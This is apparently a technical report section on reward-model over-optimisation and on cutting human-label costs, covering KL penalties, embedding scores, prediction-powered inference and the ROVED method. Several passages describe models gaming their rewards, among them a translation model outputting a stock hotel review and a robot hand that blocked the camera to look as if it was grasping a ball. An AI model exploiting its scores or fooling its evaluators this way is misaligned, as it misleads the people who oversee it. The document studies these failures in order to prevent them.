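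$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

When the data are the tighter limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 3.03 to 3.39, or about 12%. At \$0.50 each, the extra 90,000 comparisons cost \$45,000. The percentage gain depends on how much comparisons on one prompt help with another. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the same purchase raises the upper limit by about 32%.

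Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the preferences. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and measured the best result each could reach using best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. These results clearly rule out linear growth with $M$, but barely separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger reward models. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit was a little looser, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

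A developer can't yet use the formula to choose a KL budget. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0, which is the logarithm of about 3,000. Taken literally, the formula implies that comparisons beyond the first 3,000 should have made no difference, but quality kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The relevance $p$ would explain this, but nobody knows its value in advance. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training for later.

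The law does not carry over directly to a fixed embedding score, which uses no comparisons and so has no $M$. New references might help, but no one has shown that their effect follows the same law. The score in the proof also equals the expected quality given the data, so its errors come only from what the data leave unknown. An encoder that rates a reversed instruction above a paraphrase makes a systematic error, and optimising its score can push quality below its starting level.

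If quality is normally distributed, the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$ also applies to embedding scores, because it holds for any policy, whatever score the policy maximises. A KL divergence of 2 allows a gain in quality of at most two standard deviations, and the gain from optimising an embedding score may be far smaller.

### How do scores trained on human choices fail?

Image generation allows a fairly direct comparison. CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches the prompt. PickScore and HPS also start from CLIP, but their developers trained them further on people's choices between images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that models learn to exploit both kinds of score.

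Rewards for matching the prompt, such as CLIP similarity, lead to deformed objects. For instance, a model may distort the letters in an image because this makes them easier for a text-recognition program to read. Rewards for visual appeal, such as PickScore and HPS, lead to oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. Late in training, the images also become monotonous because the model keeps producing the few styles that score highest. Some reward models also seem to score leftover noise as if it were fine texture.

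| Score | Where its standard comes from | What training against it produced |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | Human ratings of translations | The same hotel review for many sentences |
| BARTScore | A language model's probabilities | "Mallorca!" repeated |
| Recall of human critiques | Critiques written by people | Far too many criticisms |
| CLIP similarity | Images and their captions | Deformed objects |
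| PickScore and HPS | Human choices between images | Garish colours and a narrow style |

Models trained on similarity rewards scored well on similarity but neglected whatever the score didn't measure, while models trained on preference rewards exaggerated something people had liked in moderation. The 710-word answers in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the reward model was trained on comparisons, fit the second pattern. BLEURT fits neither, because it rewarded a hotel review as a translation of an unrelated sentence, which people had never preferred. Training a score on human judgements clearly doesn't prevent absurd results on outputs that the judges never saw.

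Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied Direct Preference Optimization and two similar methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. As the models moved away from their starting point, win rates rose and then fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. Many runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest.

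Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length wasn't the only thing the models exploited. Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often each trained model ranked pairs of summaries the same way people had. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the model's own summaries.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

The KL penalty, the most common safeguard, worked like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, real quality was the same with or without the penalty, which only made the policy settle sooner. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. If it holds, the penalty is useful only when its strength happens to stop the policy near the peak in real quality, and the score doesn't show where that peak is.

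A KL penalty also protects unevenly. Suppose ordinary answers score 0.70 and a stock sentence scores 0.87, and the starting model writes that sentence with probability $q$. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy writes the stock sentence more often than everything else together when

$$\frac{0.87 - 0.70}{\beta} > \log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With $\beta = 0.02$, the left side is 8.5. If the starting model gave the stock sentence a probability of one in a million, the right side is 13.8 and the penalty keeps the sentence rare. At one in a thousand, the right side is 6.9 and the sentence comes to dominate the output. So the penalty is weakest against phrases the starting model already produces often, which are also the easiest to find during training.

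Reversing the direction of the divergence helps with this. The usual penalty compares the policy with the starting model on outputs that the policy writes, so a policy can drop nearly everything it used to write at a modest cost. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method called DDRL that adds

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

to the training loss, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real examples. This term grows without limit as the policy stops producing things that occur in the data. Its developers tested it on image and video models with over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. Apart from a constant, the term is the same as the loss for reproducing reference texts, so it is the remedy that Yan and colleagues had mixed into their BLEURT training. Anyone who has references for an embedding score already has the data for it. The price is that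 the references then hold the policy back where they are mediocre.

### Stopping early and combining scores

Early stopping requires a measure other than the reward. In the BLEURT experiment, the version of the model with the highest BLEURT score wrote hotel reviews. Before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had all improved, although BLEU and BERTScore had already slipped a little. A developer who saved copies of the model during training and tracked a second score could have kept those gains.

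The second score should have different weaknesses from the first. Yan and colleagues found that scores built on the same pretrained encoder tend to move together during training. BLEURT and BERTScore both use BERT-type encoders, and COMET and UniTE share another. Agreement from a second cosine score based on a similar encoder is therefore weak evidence that the first is right. Counting repeated outputs would have caught the repetition in the hotel reviews with almost no extra work.

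Combining scores in the reward makes exploitation harder, because an output has to do well on all of them. But in a sum, a large gain on one score can offset a loss on another. The Tibetan reward allowed this for mixed-language answers. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the similarity reward only when the judge had also picked the right answer, so a good critique with the wrong choice received no reward. They also trained a scorer to predict this reward for pairs without a human critique, and kept updating it during training to keep up with the policy's changing outputs.

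Other safeguards in the survey target particular symptoms. GARDO lowers the reward for images on which the reward model is uncertain, because exploits tend to be among them. DiverseGRPO clusters each prompt's images by their CLIP embeddings and adds a bonus to images in small clusters. This increased diversity by 13% to 18% without a loss of quality. The bonus uses embeddings only to measure how much images differ, which is an easier task than judging which image is better.

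### Checks by people

All of these safeguards depend on automatic measures, which can share a fault. The best protection against that is to check the results against some human judgements not used in training. A collapse like BLEURT's is easy to detect. Two nearly identical reviews made up 36% of the translations, so someone who reads ten translations at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least two copies of them.

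Detecting slower damage takes a few hundred comparisons between a new version and the starting model, about as many as an audit of the score requires. Rare but serious errors, such as wrong doses or reversed instructions, need their own test set, because a random sample will contain few of them.

Human checks are open to the same selection effect as any other score. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a model and tests each one on a separate set of 100 comparisons. The version with the highest win rate will look about nine points better than it is, by chance. A fair estimate of its quality requires new comparisons, made after the version is chosen.

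People can also be fooled in consistent ways. Gao and colleagues recall an early OpenAI experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback from video, learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it were grasping the ball without touching it. A second camera angle would have revealed the trick, but more votes on the same video would not have.

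## Can a few human labels correct many cheap scores?

A developer with an embedding score for every output and human judgements for a few hundred can use the judgements to correct the average score, which shows how good a model is overall. The statistical methods for this are well understood. But training also depends on how outputs rank against each other, and correcting the average doesn't change the ranking. The best evidence on correcting individual scores comes from robot learning, where a method called ROVED needed only a fifth to a half of the usual number of preference labels.

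### Correcting an average

Suppose a model writes 20,000 summaries, and their embedding scores average 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. People mark another 200 randomly chosen summaries from the same model on the same scale. These 200 average 0.66 from people and 0.78 from the embedding score. The embedding score is therefore about 0.12 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the 20,000 summaries is 0.68.

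If $y$ is a human mark, $f$ an embedding score, $n$ the number of marked outputs and $N$ the number of others, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

This estimate is right on average however poor the score is, because it adds the average of $f$ once and subtracts it once. The method's usual name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) had already applied much the same idea to BLEU, ROUGE and an embedding score.

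One can also start from the human average, 0.66, and add the difference between 0.80 and 0.78. The 200 marked summaries scored slightly below the rest, so they were probably slightly worse, and the estimate goes up by 0.02 to allow for this. If the score had little to do with quality, the adjustment would only add noise. A later version therefore multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n).$$

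With unlimited cheap scores, $\bar f_N$ is practically exact, and the remaining uncertainty comes from averaging $y - \lambda f$ over $n$ outputs. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\Big).$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = \text{Cov}(y,f)/\sigma_f^2$, where it equals $\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, with $\rho$ the correlation between score and label. Without the scores, the variance would be $\sigma_y^2/n$. So $n$ labels combined with the scores are as precise as

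$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels alone. As *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes, $\rho^2$ is the share of the variance in the labels that the score explains.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Each label is worth | Labels needed instead of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 455 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 375 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 95 |

These are upper limits. With ten cheap scores per label instead of an unlimited number, the factor at $\rho = 0.9$ is 3.8.

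The developer also has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few labels, and a bad estimate can make the result worse than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the scores help only if $\rho$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 with $n = 20$ labels and 0.10 with $n = 102$. Using the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and compute the average also tends to make the reported margin of error too small. The developer can fix this by choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the labels and computing the average on the other, then swapping the halves, but this raises the threshold to 0.35 for 20 labels.

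### What can real scores save?

Agreement rates roughly indicate $\rho$. If two models are equally good, each label records which model's answer a person preferred, and a score agrees with a share $a$ of the labels and errs equally often in both directions, then $\rho = 2a - 1$. BLEU with five references agreed with users on 74.2% of Arena pairs, so $\rho$ would be about 0.48 and each label would count as 1.3 labels. The 27-billion-parameter reward model agreed on 77.6%, so each label would count as 1.4. An audit that needs 500 labels without a score would need about 383 with BLEU or 348 with the reward model, saving less than \$80 in either case at \$0.50 per label. A score would have to agree with people on 85% of pairs to halve the number of labels.

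That may be impossible if people disagree with one another. Chaganty and colleagues separate the two sources of error. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between the score and the average judgement of many people, and let $\gamma$ be the variance between people judging the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. Each label is then worth

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}.$$

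In their data on the overall quality of news summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect score could only halve the number of labels needed.

Their embedding score compared the sentence vectors of a summary and its reference. For one summarisation model, using this score made each human rating of overall quality as informative as 1.06 ratings without it. The factor rose to 1.15 when people corrected the summaries instead and the size of the correction served as the label, because people differed less in how much they corrected than in how they rated ($\gamma$ was 0.36). But a correction cost about \$0.40 and a rating \$0.15, so on these figures ratings still gave more precision per dollar, relative to how much the summaries varied.

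The cheap scores lowered the cost of evaluation by 7% to 13%. The embedding score often failed on individual summaries. Of 2,000 summaries, 18% had a similarity above 0.5 but needed heavy editing, and 14.5% had a lower similarity but needed little editing. One summary scored 0.72 although it contained the same statement twice, each time with a different organisation.

The encoder dates from 2017, so a current one may do better. A developer could also leave out unreliable scores. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using scores only in regions where they correlate with the labels can give a more precise estimate than using them everywhere. For example, BLEU agreed with people least on mathematics, so a developer might ignore its scores there. However, finding these regions also requires labels.

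### When the model is better than its judge

Language models acting as judges also produce cheap labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is right about a model's outputs no more often than the model succeeds at its task, correcting the judge's verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the judge gives.

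Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 prompts, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly and catches all ten failures. The judge's ten mistakes must then be good answers, so it is wrong about half of the 20 answers it marks as failures. In this case $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. As the model's success rate and the judge's accuracy rise together toward 100%, this factor approaches 2.

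The proof assumes that each output either passes or fails, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that people label a random sample. It covers every unbiased estimate that uses only the labels and verdicts and doesn't model how they depend on the prompt. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for graded scores with the weighted estimate above. They also show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could raise the limit to 4. A judge might be this accurate where checking an answer is much easier than writing it.

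In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, pass-or-fail verdicts usually stayed well below the limit, and exceeded it only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With graded scores, Llama 3.1 405B also slightly exceeded it when judging Llama 3 70B. Dorner and colleagues add that in earlier studies, correcting language-model judges rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

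The limit also applies to embedding scores. If a new version of a model beats the old one in 80% of comparisons, a score that agrees with people on 74% of comparisons can at most double the value of the labels. If the two versions are nearly equal, the new one wins about 50% of comparisons and the theorem does not apply, but the calculation from agreement rates shows that the score multiplies the value of the labels by only 1.3.

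A judge can agree with human labels on most answers and still not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the labels on 82% of answers ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), and its pass rate equals the model's success rate, but its verdicts save no labels because their correlation with the labels is zero.

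Without correction, a judge's scores can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on every question the judge gets right and on some the judge gets wrong. Each of these extra right answers contradicts the judge, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score. Scores based on similarity to a reference answer have the same weakness.

### Why a corrected average is not a corrected reward

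Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same distribution. A random sample of one model's outputs meets this condition, but training changes the model. Suppose that before training the scores average 0.70 and the human marks average 0.65, so the correction is -0.05. After training, the model writes a stock sentence that scores 0.87, as in the BLEURT experiment. The old correction gives an estimate of 0.82, although people would mark the sentence close to zero. Labelling the new outputs would show that the model had collapsed to a stock sentence, but would not prevent it.

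The method has a second problem even if the outputs stay the same. It subtracts one constant from the average, and subtracting 0.12 from every reward doesn't change which output scores highest. GRPO's normalisation cancels both the constant and a positive $\lambda$, so the policy would learn exactly what it would from the uncorrected scores.

In principle, human labels can correct the training update instead, because it is also an average over outputs. The algorithm would compute the update from cheap scores, then add the average change from replacing those scores with human labels on a random sample of outputs. The sample has to come from the current policy, so each update needs its own labels. At 20 labels per update, 1,000 updates would need 20,000 labels, which would cost \$10,000 at \$0.50 each.

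A cheaper option is to learn a correction that depends on the output, for example by training a network to predict $y - f$. Adding its prediction to the embedding score gives a reward model that starts from similarity. PrefBERT and the small scorers on frozen embeddings also learn from human or AI judgements which parts of an embedding matter. However, $n/(1-\rho^2)$ doesn't give the number of labels such a network needs, which depends on how varied the score's errors are and how well the network generalises to unlabelled outputs.

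### ROVED

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) learned such a correction for a simulated robot arm. Its method, ROVED, scores each camera image by its cosine similarity to a written goal, such as "open the door". It adds up the scores over 50 steps of behaviour, compares two such segments and labels the one with the higher total "better". ROVED trains a small reward model on these labels using the Bradley–Terry formula, then uses that model to train the policy.

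Some pairs go to an "oracle", which may be a person or a large vision-language model. To decide which, ROVED compares the embedding's label with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gives probability $P$ to the segment that the embedding chose, their disagreement is the KL divergence between label and prediction,

$$D = -\log P.$$

ROVED keeps the label if $D$ is below a lower threshold, and flips it if $D$ is above an upper one. Pairs in between are candidates for the oracle. The upper threshold is $3\log 10$, about 6.9, so ROVED flips a label only if the reward model gives it less than one chance in a thousand. The lower threshold changes during training:

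$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\log \ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell + \beta_t\, s.$$

Here $\ell$ is the largest loss among the pairs that passed the filter at the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of $D$, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1. If $\ell$ and $s$ are both 0.5, for example, the threshold falls from 2.4 to 1.4. At the lower value, the rule is:

| Reward model's probability for the embedding's choice | What ROVED does |
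|---|---|
| Above 24% | Keeps the label |
| 0.1% to 24% | May ask the oracle |
| Below 0.1% | Flips the label |

In this example, ROVED mostly sends the oracle pairs where the reward model clearly disagrees with the embedding. When the reward model's prediction is 50%, the pair keeps the embedding's label. ROVED therefore selects pairs more for disagreement than for uncertainty, although Ghosh and colleagues call the middle group uncertain.

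The oracle's answers also improve the embeddings. The original encoder stays frozen, and two small networks on top of it, one for images and one for text, learn from the oracle's choices. The image network also trains without labels by predicting the robot's action between two successive images. This teaches it which visual changes the robot causes.

Each ROVED run starts with 250 oracle labels, then draws 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and sends at most 32 to the oracle. The reward model learns from 30,000 labels in total, most of them from the embeddings.

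### How many labels did ROVED save?

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight tasks, such as closing a window, against PEBBLE, which trains its reward model on oracle labels alone. They averaged the results over five runs. On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It needed 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into place and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. Two other label-saving methods, SURF and MRN, did worse than ROVED with the same number of labels.

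Neither of the two encoders tested, LIV and DecisionNCE, achieved meaningful success when its embedding scores alone served as the reward, although their developers designed both for robots. The robots in these tests had to move an object precisely, unlike the humanoid that learned to kneel from CLIP similarity.

The savings were larger when the robot had already learned a related task. With embeddings adapted to that task, ROVED needed as few as 2,500 labels to match a PEBBLE run with 25,000. At \$0.50 per label, the cost would fall from \$12,500 to \$1,250. The 2,500 labels appear to cover only the new task, so a developer would also have to pay for labels on the earlier one. Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of transfer, from opening a door to opening a drawer and from closing a window to opening it, and the smallest saving was 75%.

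They also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the embeddings didn't learn from the oracle, success rose and then fell, which the paper attributes to the missing feedback. The same happened without the action-prediction exercise. The embeddings did learn from the oracle in that run, but the oracle had labelled earlier, clumsier behaviour, so they became less reliable as the policy improved. Choosing pairs for the oracle at random was worse than the full method, but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding adapted embedding labels to the oracle's, and choosing pairs carefully added more.

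These savings can exceed the factor of two without contradicting Dorner and colleagues, because their theorem concerns estimating an average with a fixed judge, whereas ROVED improves the judge and uses it to train a policy. For the baseline, PEBBLE, Ghosh and colleagues looked for the smallest label budget with which it succeeded more than half the time on each task, so matching PEBBLE doesn't necessarily mean solving the task reliably.

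### Who answered the questions?

The paper does not say who or what the oracle was in the main experiments, and it describes no human annotators. *Preference VLM* (2025), apparently an earlier version with five of the tasks, calls the labels "human feedback". But five PEBBLE runs with 25,000 labels each need 125,000 comparisons, which would take almost a year at the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators' pace of 2,500 a week. The oracle was more likely a scripted rule that reads the simulator's own reward.

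ROVED's savings may not fully carry over to human labelers, because a script can give the same correct answer every time, while people get tired, disagree and can misjudge what a camera shows. ROVED adapts its embeddings using as few as a few thousand labels, so systematic errors in those labels could spread to the many labels that the embeddings produce. A test with paid annotators would show whether an 80% saving holds with human labels.

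### Sending hard cases to another model

In one set of experiments, the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro. With half as many queries (10,000 instead of 20,000), ROVED did as well as or better than an earlier method that asked Gemini about every pair. Each query took about 5 seconds, so this saved about 14 hours.

Ghosh and colleagues say that the embeddings produce a label in under 0.009 seconds, "over three orders of magnitude faster". Dividing Gemini's five seconds per label by 0.009 gives about 550, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The speed of a mixed system depends mostly on how often it queries Gemini. If a quarter of pairs go to Gemini, the average is $0.009 + 0.25 \times 5 \approx 1.26$ seconds per label, only about four times faster than using Gemini for every pair.

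*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way for language models. A fast reward model scores most outputs, and those with uncertain scores go to a slower language model that reasons before it judges. The paper combines the two because reward models trained on human preferences do poorly on unfamiliar outputs, while strong judges do better but cost too much to run on everything.

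The same routing could send the hardest pairs to people, with the language model as a middle step. At the prices in Banerjee and colleagues' study, an AI label for a helpfulness pair costs about one cent. If a tenth of pairs also go to people at \$0.50 each, the average cost per pair rises to about six cents, five of them for human labels. Routing is worthwhile only if the system can identify which pairs need a human label.

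A judge that skips hard cases can also bias the estimated win rate, as Dorner and colleagues warn. Suppose a model wins 80% of easy comparisons and 40% of hard ones, and half of all comparisons are hard. Its true win rate is 60%, but the estimate will be 80% if the judge skips the hard half. Having people label the skipped cases and counting their labels removes this bias, as long as the judge is right about the cases it keeps.

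### Which outputs should people label?

Suppose an embedding score has labelled 10,000 pairs of answers. In 2,000 of them the two scores are close, and the label is wrong half the time. In the other 8,000 the gap is large, but 400 labels are wrong because a word such as "not" reverses the meaning. A second score disagrees with the first on 1,250 pairs. These include 500 of the close errors and 100 of the large-gap errors. With 500 human labels, the developer can expect to find:

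| Pairs that people label | Errors among close pairs | Errors among large-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 50 | 20 |
| Smallest gap between the scores | 250 | 0 |
| The two scores disagree | 200 | 40 |

Labelling the closest pairs finds the most errors, but none of those where the score is wrong despite a large gap. It may also produce the least reliable labels, since people tend to disagree on close comparisons too. Labelling the pairs on which two scores disagree finds more of the large-gap errors in this example, because the second score gets some of them right. If the second encoder shared the first's weakness with negation, the two would agree on all 400 and this method would find none of them.

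The random sample finds the fewest errors, but it is the only one whose error rate directly estimates the rate in the whole set. It contains 70 errors in 500 pairs, or 14%, the same rate as the whole set, which has 1,400 errors. The closest pairs would suggest a rate of 50%. A developer can correct for uneven selection by weighting each label by one divided by its chance of selection. This can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, so some labels have to go to pairs that look easy.

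All three methods also depend on when the developer draws the outputs. Without its action-prediction exercise, ROVED got worse as the policy moved away from the behaviour the oracle had labelled. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the same problem in summarisation by labelling new outputs throughout training. Spreading a budget of 2,000 labels over four stages of training gives 500 for each new version of the policy, enough to audit it to within about four percentage points. Spending all 2,000 at the start would halve that margin, but only for the initial model, which training soon changes. Old labels are still useful for training the scorer, but the audit has to use new ones.

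### Confident errors

In the drug-trial example, the dangerous instruction scored about 0.06 higher than a correct paraphrase would. A gap of that size can be large for answers to the same prompt, so a rule that sends only close-scoring pairs to a person would not send this one. Averaging several scorers trained on the same labels may not help, because they can all learn the same mistake.

ROVED's filter can miss such errors too, because its reward model learns mostly from embedding labels. If the model learns one of their errors and gives the wrong segment a probability of 95%, the disagreement $D$ is only 0.05, far below the threshold, so the wrong label stays. The reward model might eventually reverse the label, but only if other labels correct the model first.

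*Preference VLM* tested the filter on embedding labels alone. It brought no significant improvement, because the reward model used to identify reliable labels had itself been trained on bad ones. The paper concludes that filtering amplified the errors. ROVED's first 250 oracle labels therefore serve a different purpose from the later ones, because they give the reward model some information that did not come from the embeddings.

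Reward errors do the most damage during training when the score is too high. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports that several rewards from vision-language models worked poorly for training robots, and attributes this to false positives, where the model gives a high reward for a failed attempt. A policy that finds such a failure will repeat it, and if the reward is high each time, the scores give no sign of the error. The paper's method, Demo2Reward, uses demonstrations to reduce false positives. On a physical robot task, policies trained with it did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

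For text, a developer can use part of each label budget on random outputs and part on the highest-scoring ones. If 4% of outputs contain a confident error, 100 random labels have a 98% chance of including at least one such output. High-scoring outputs are worth checking separately because training will make them more common. Once people find a reversed instruction, the developer can search for other outputs that differ from their reference by only a word or two and have people label those next.
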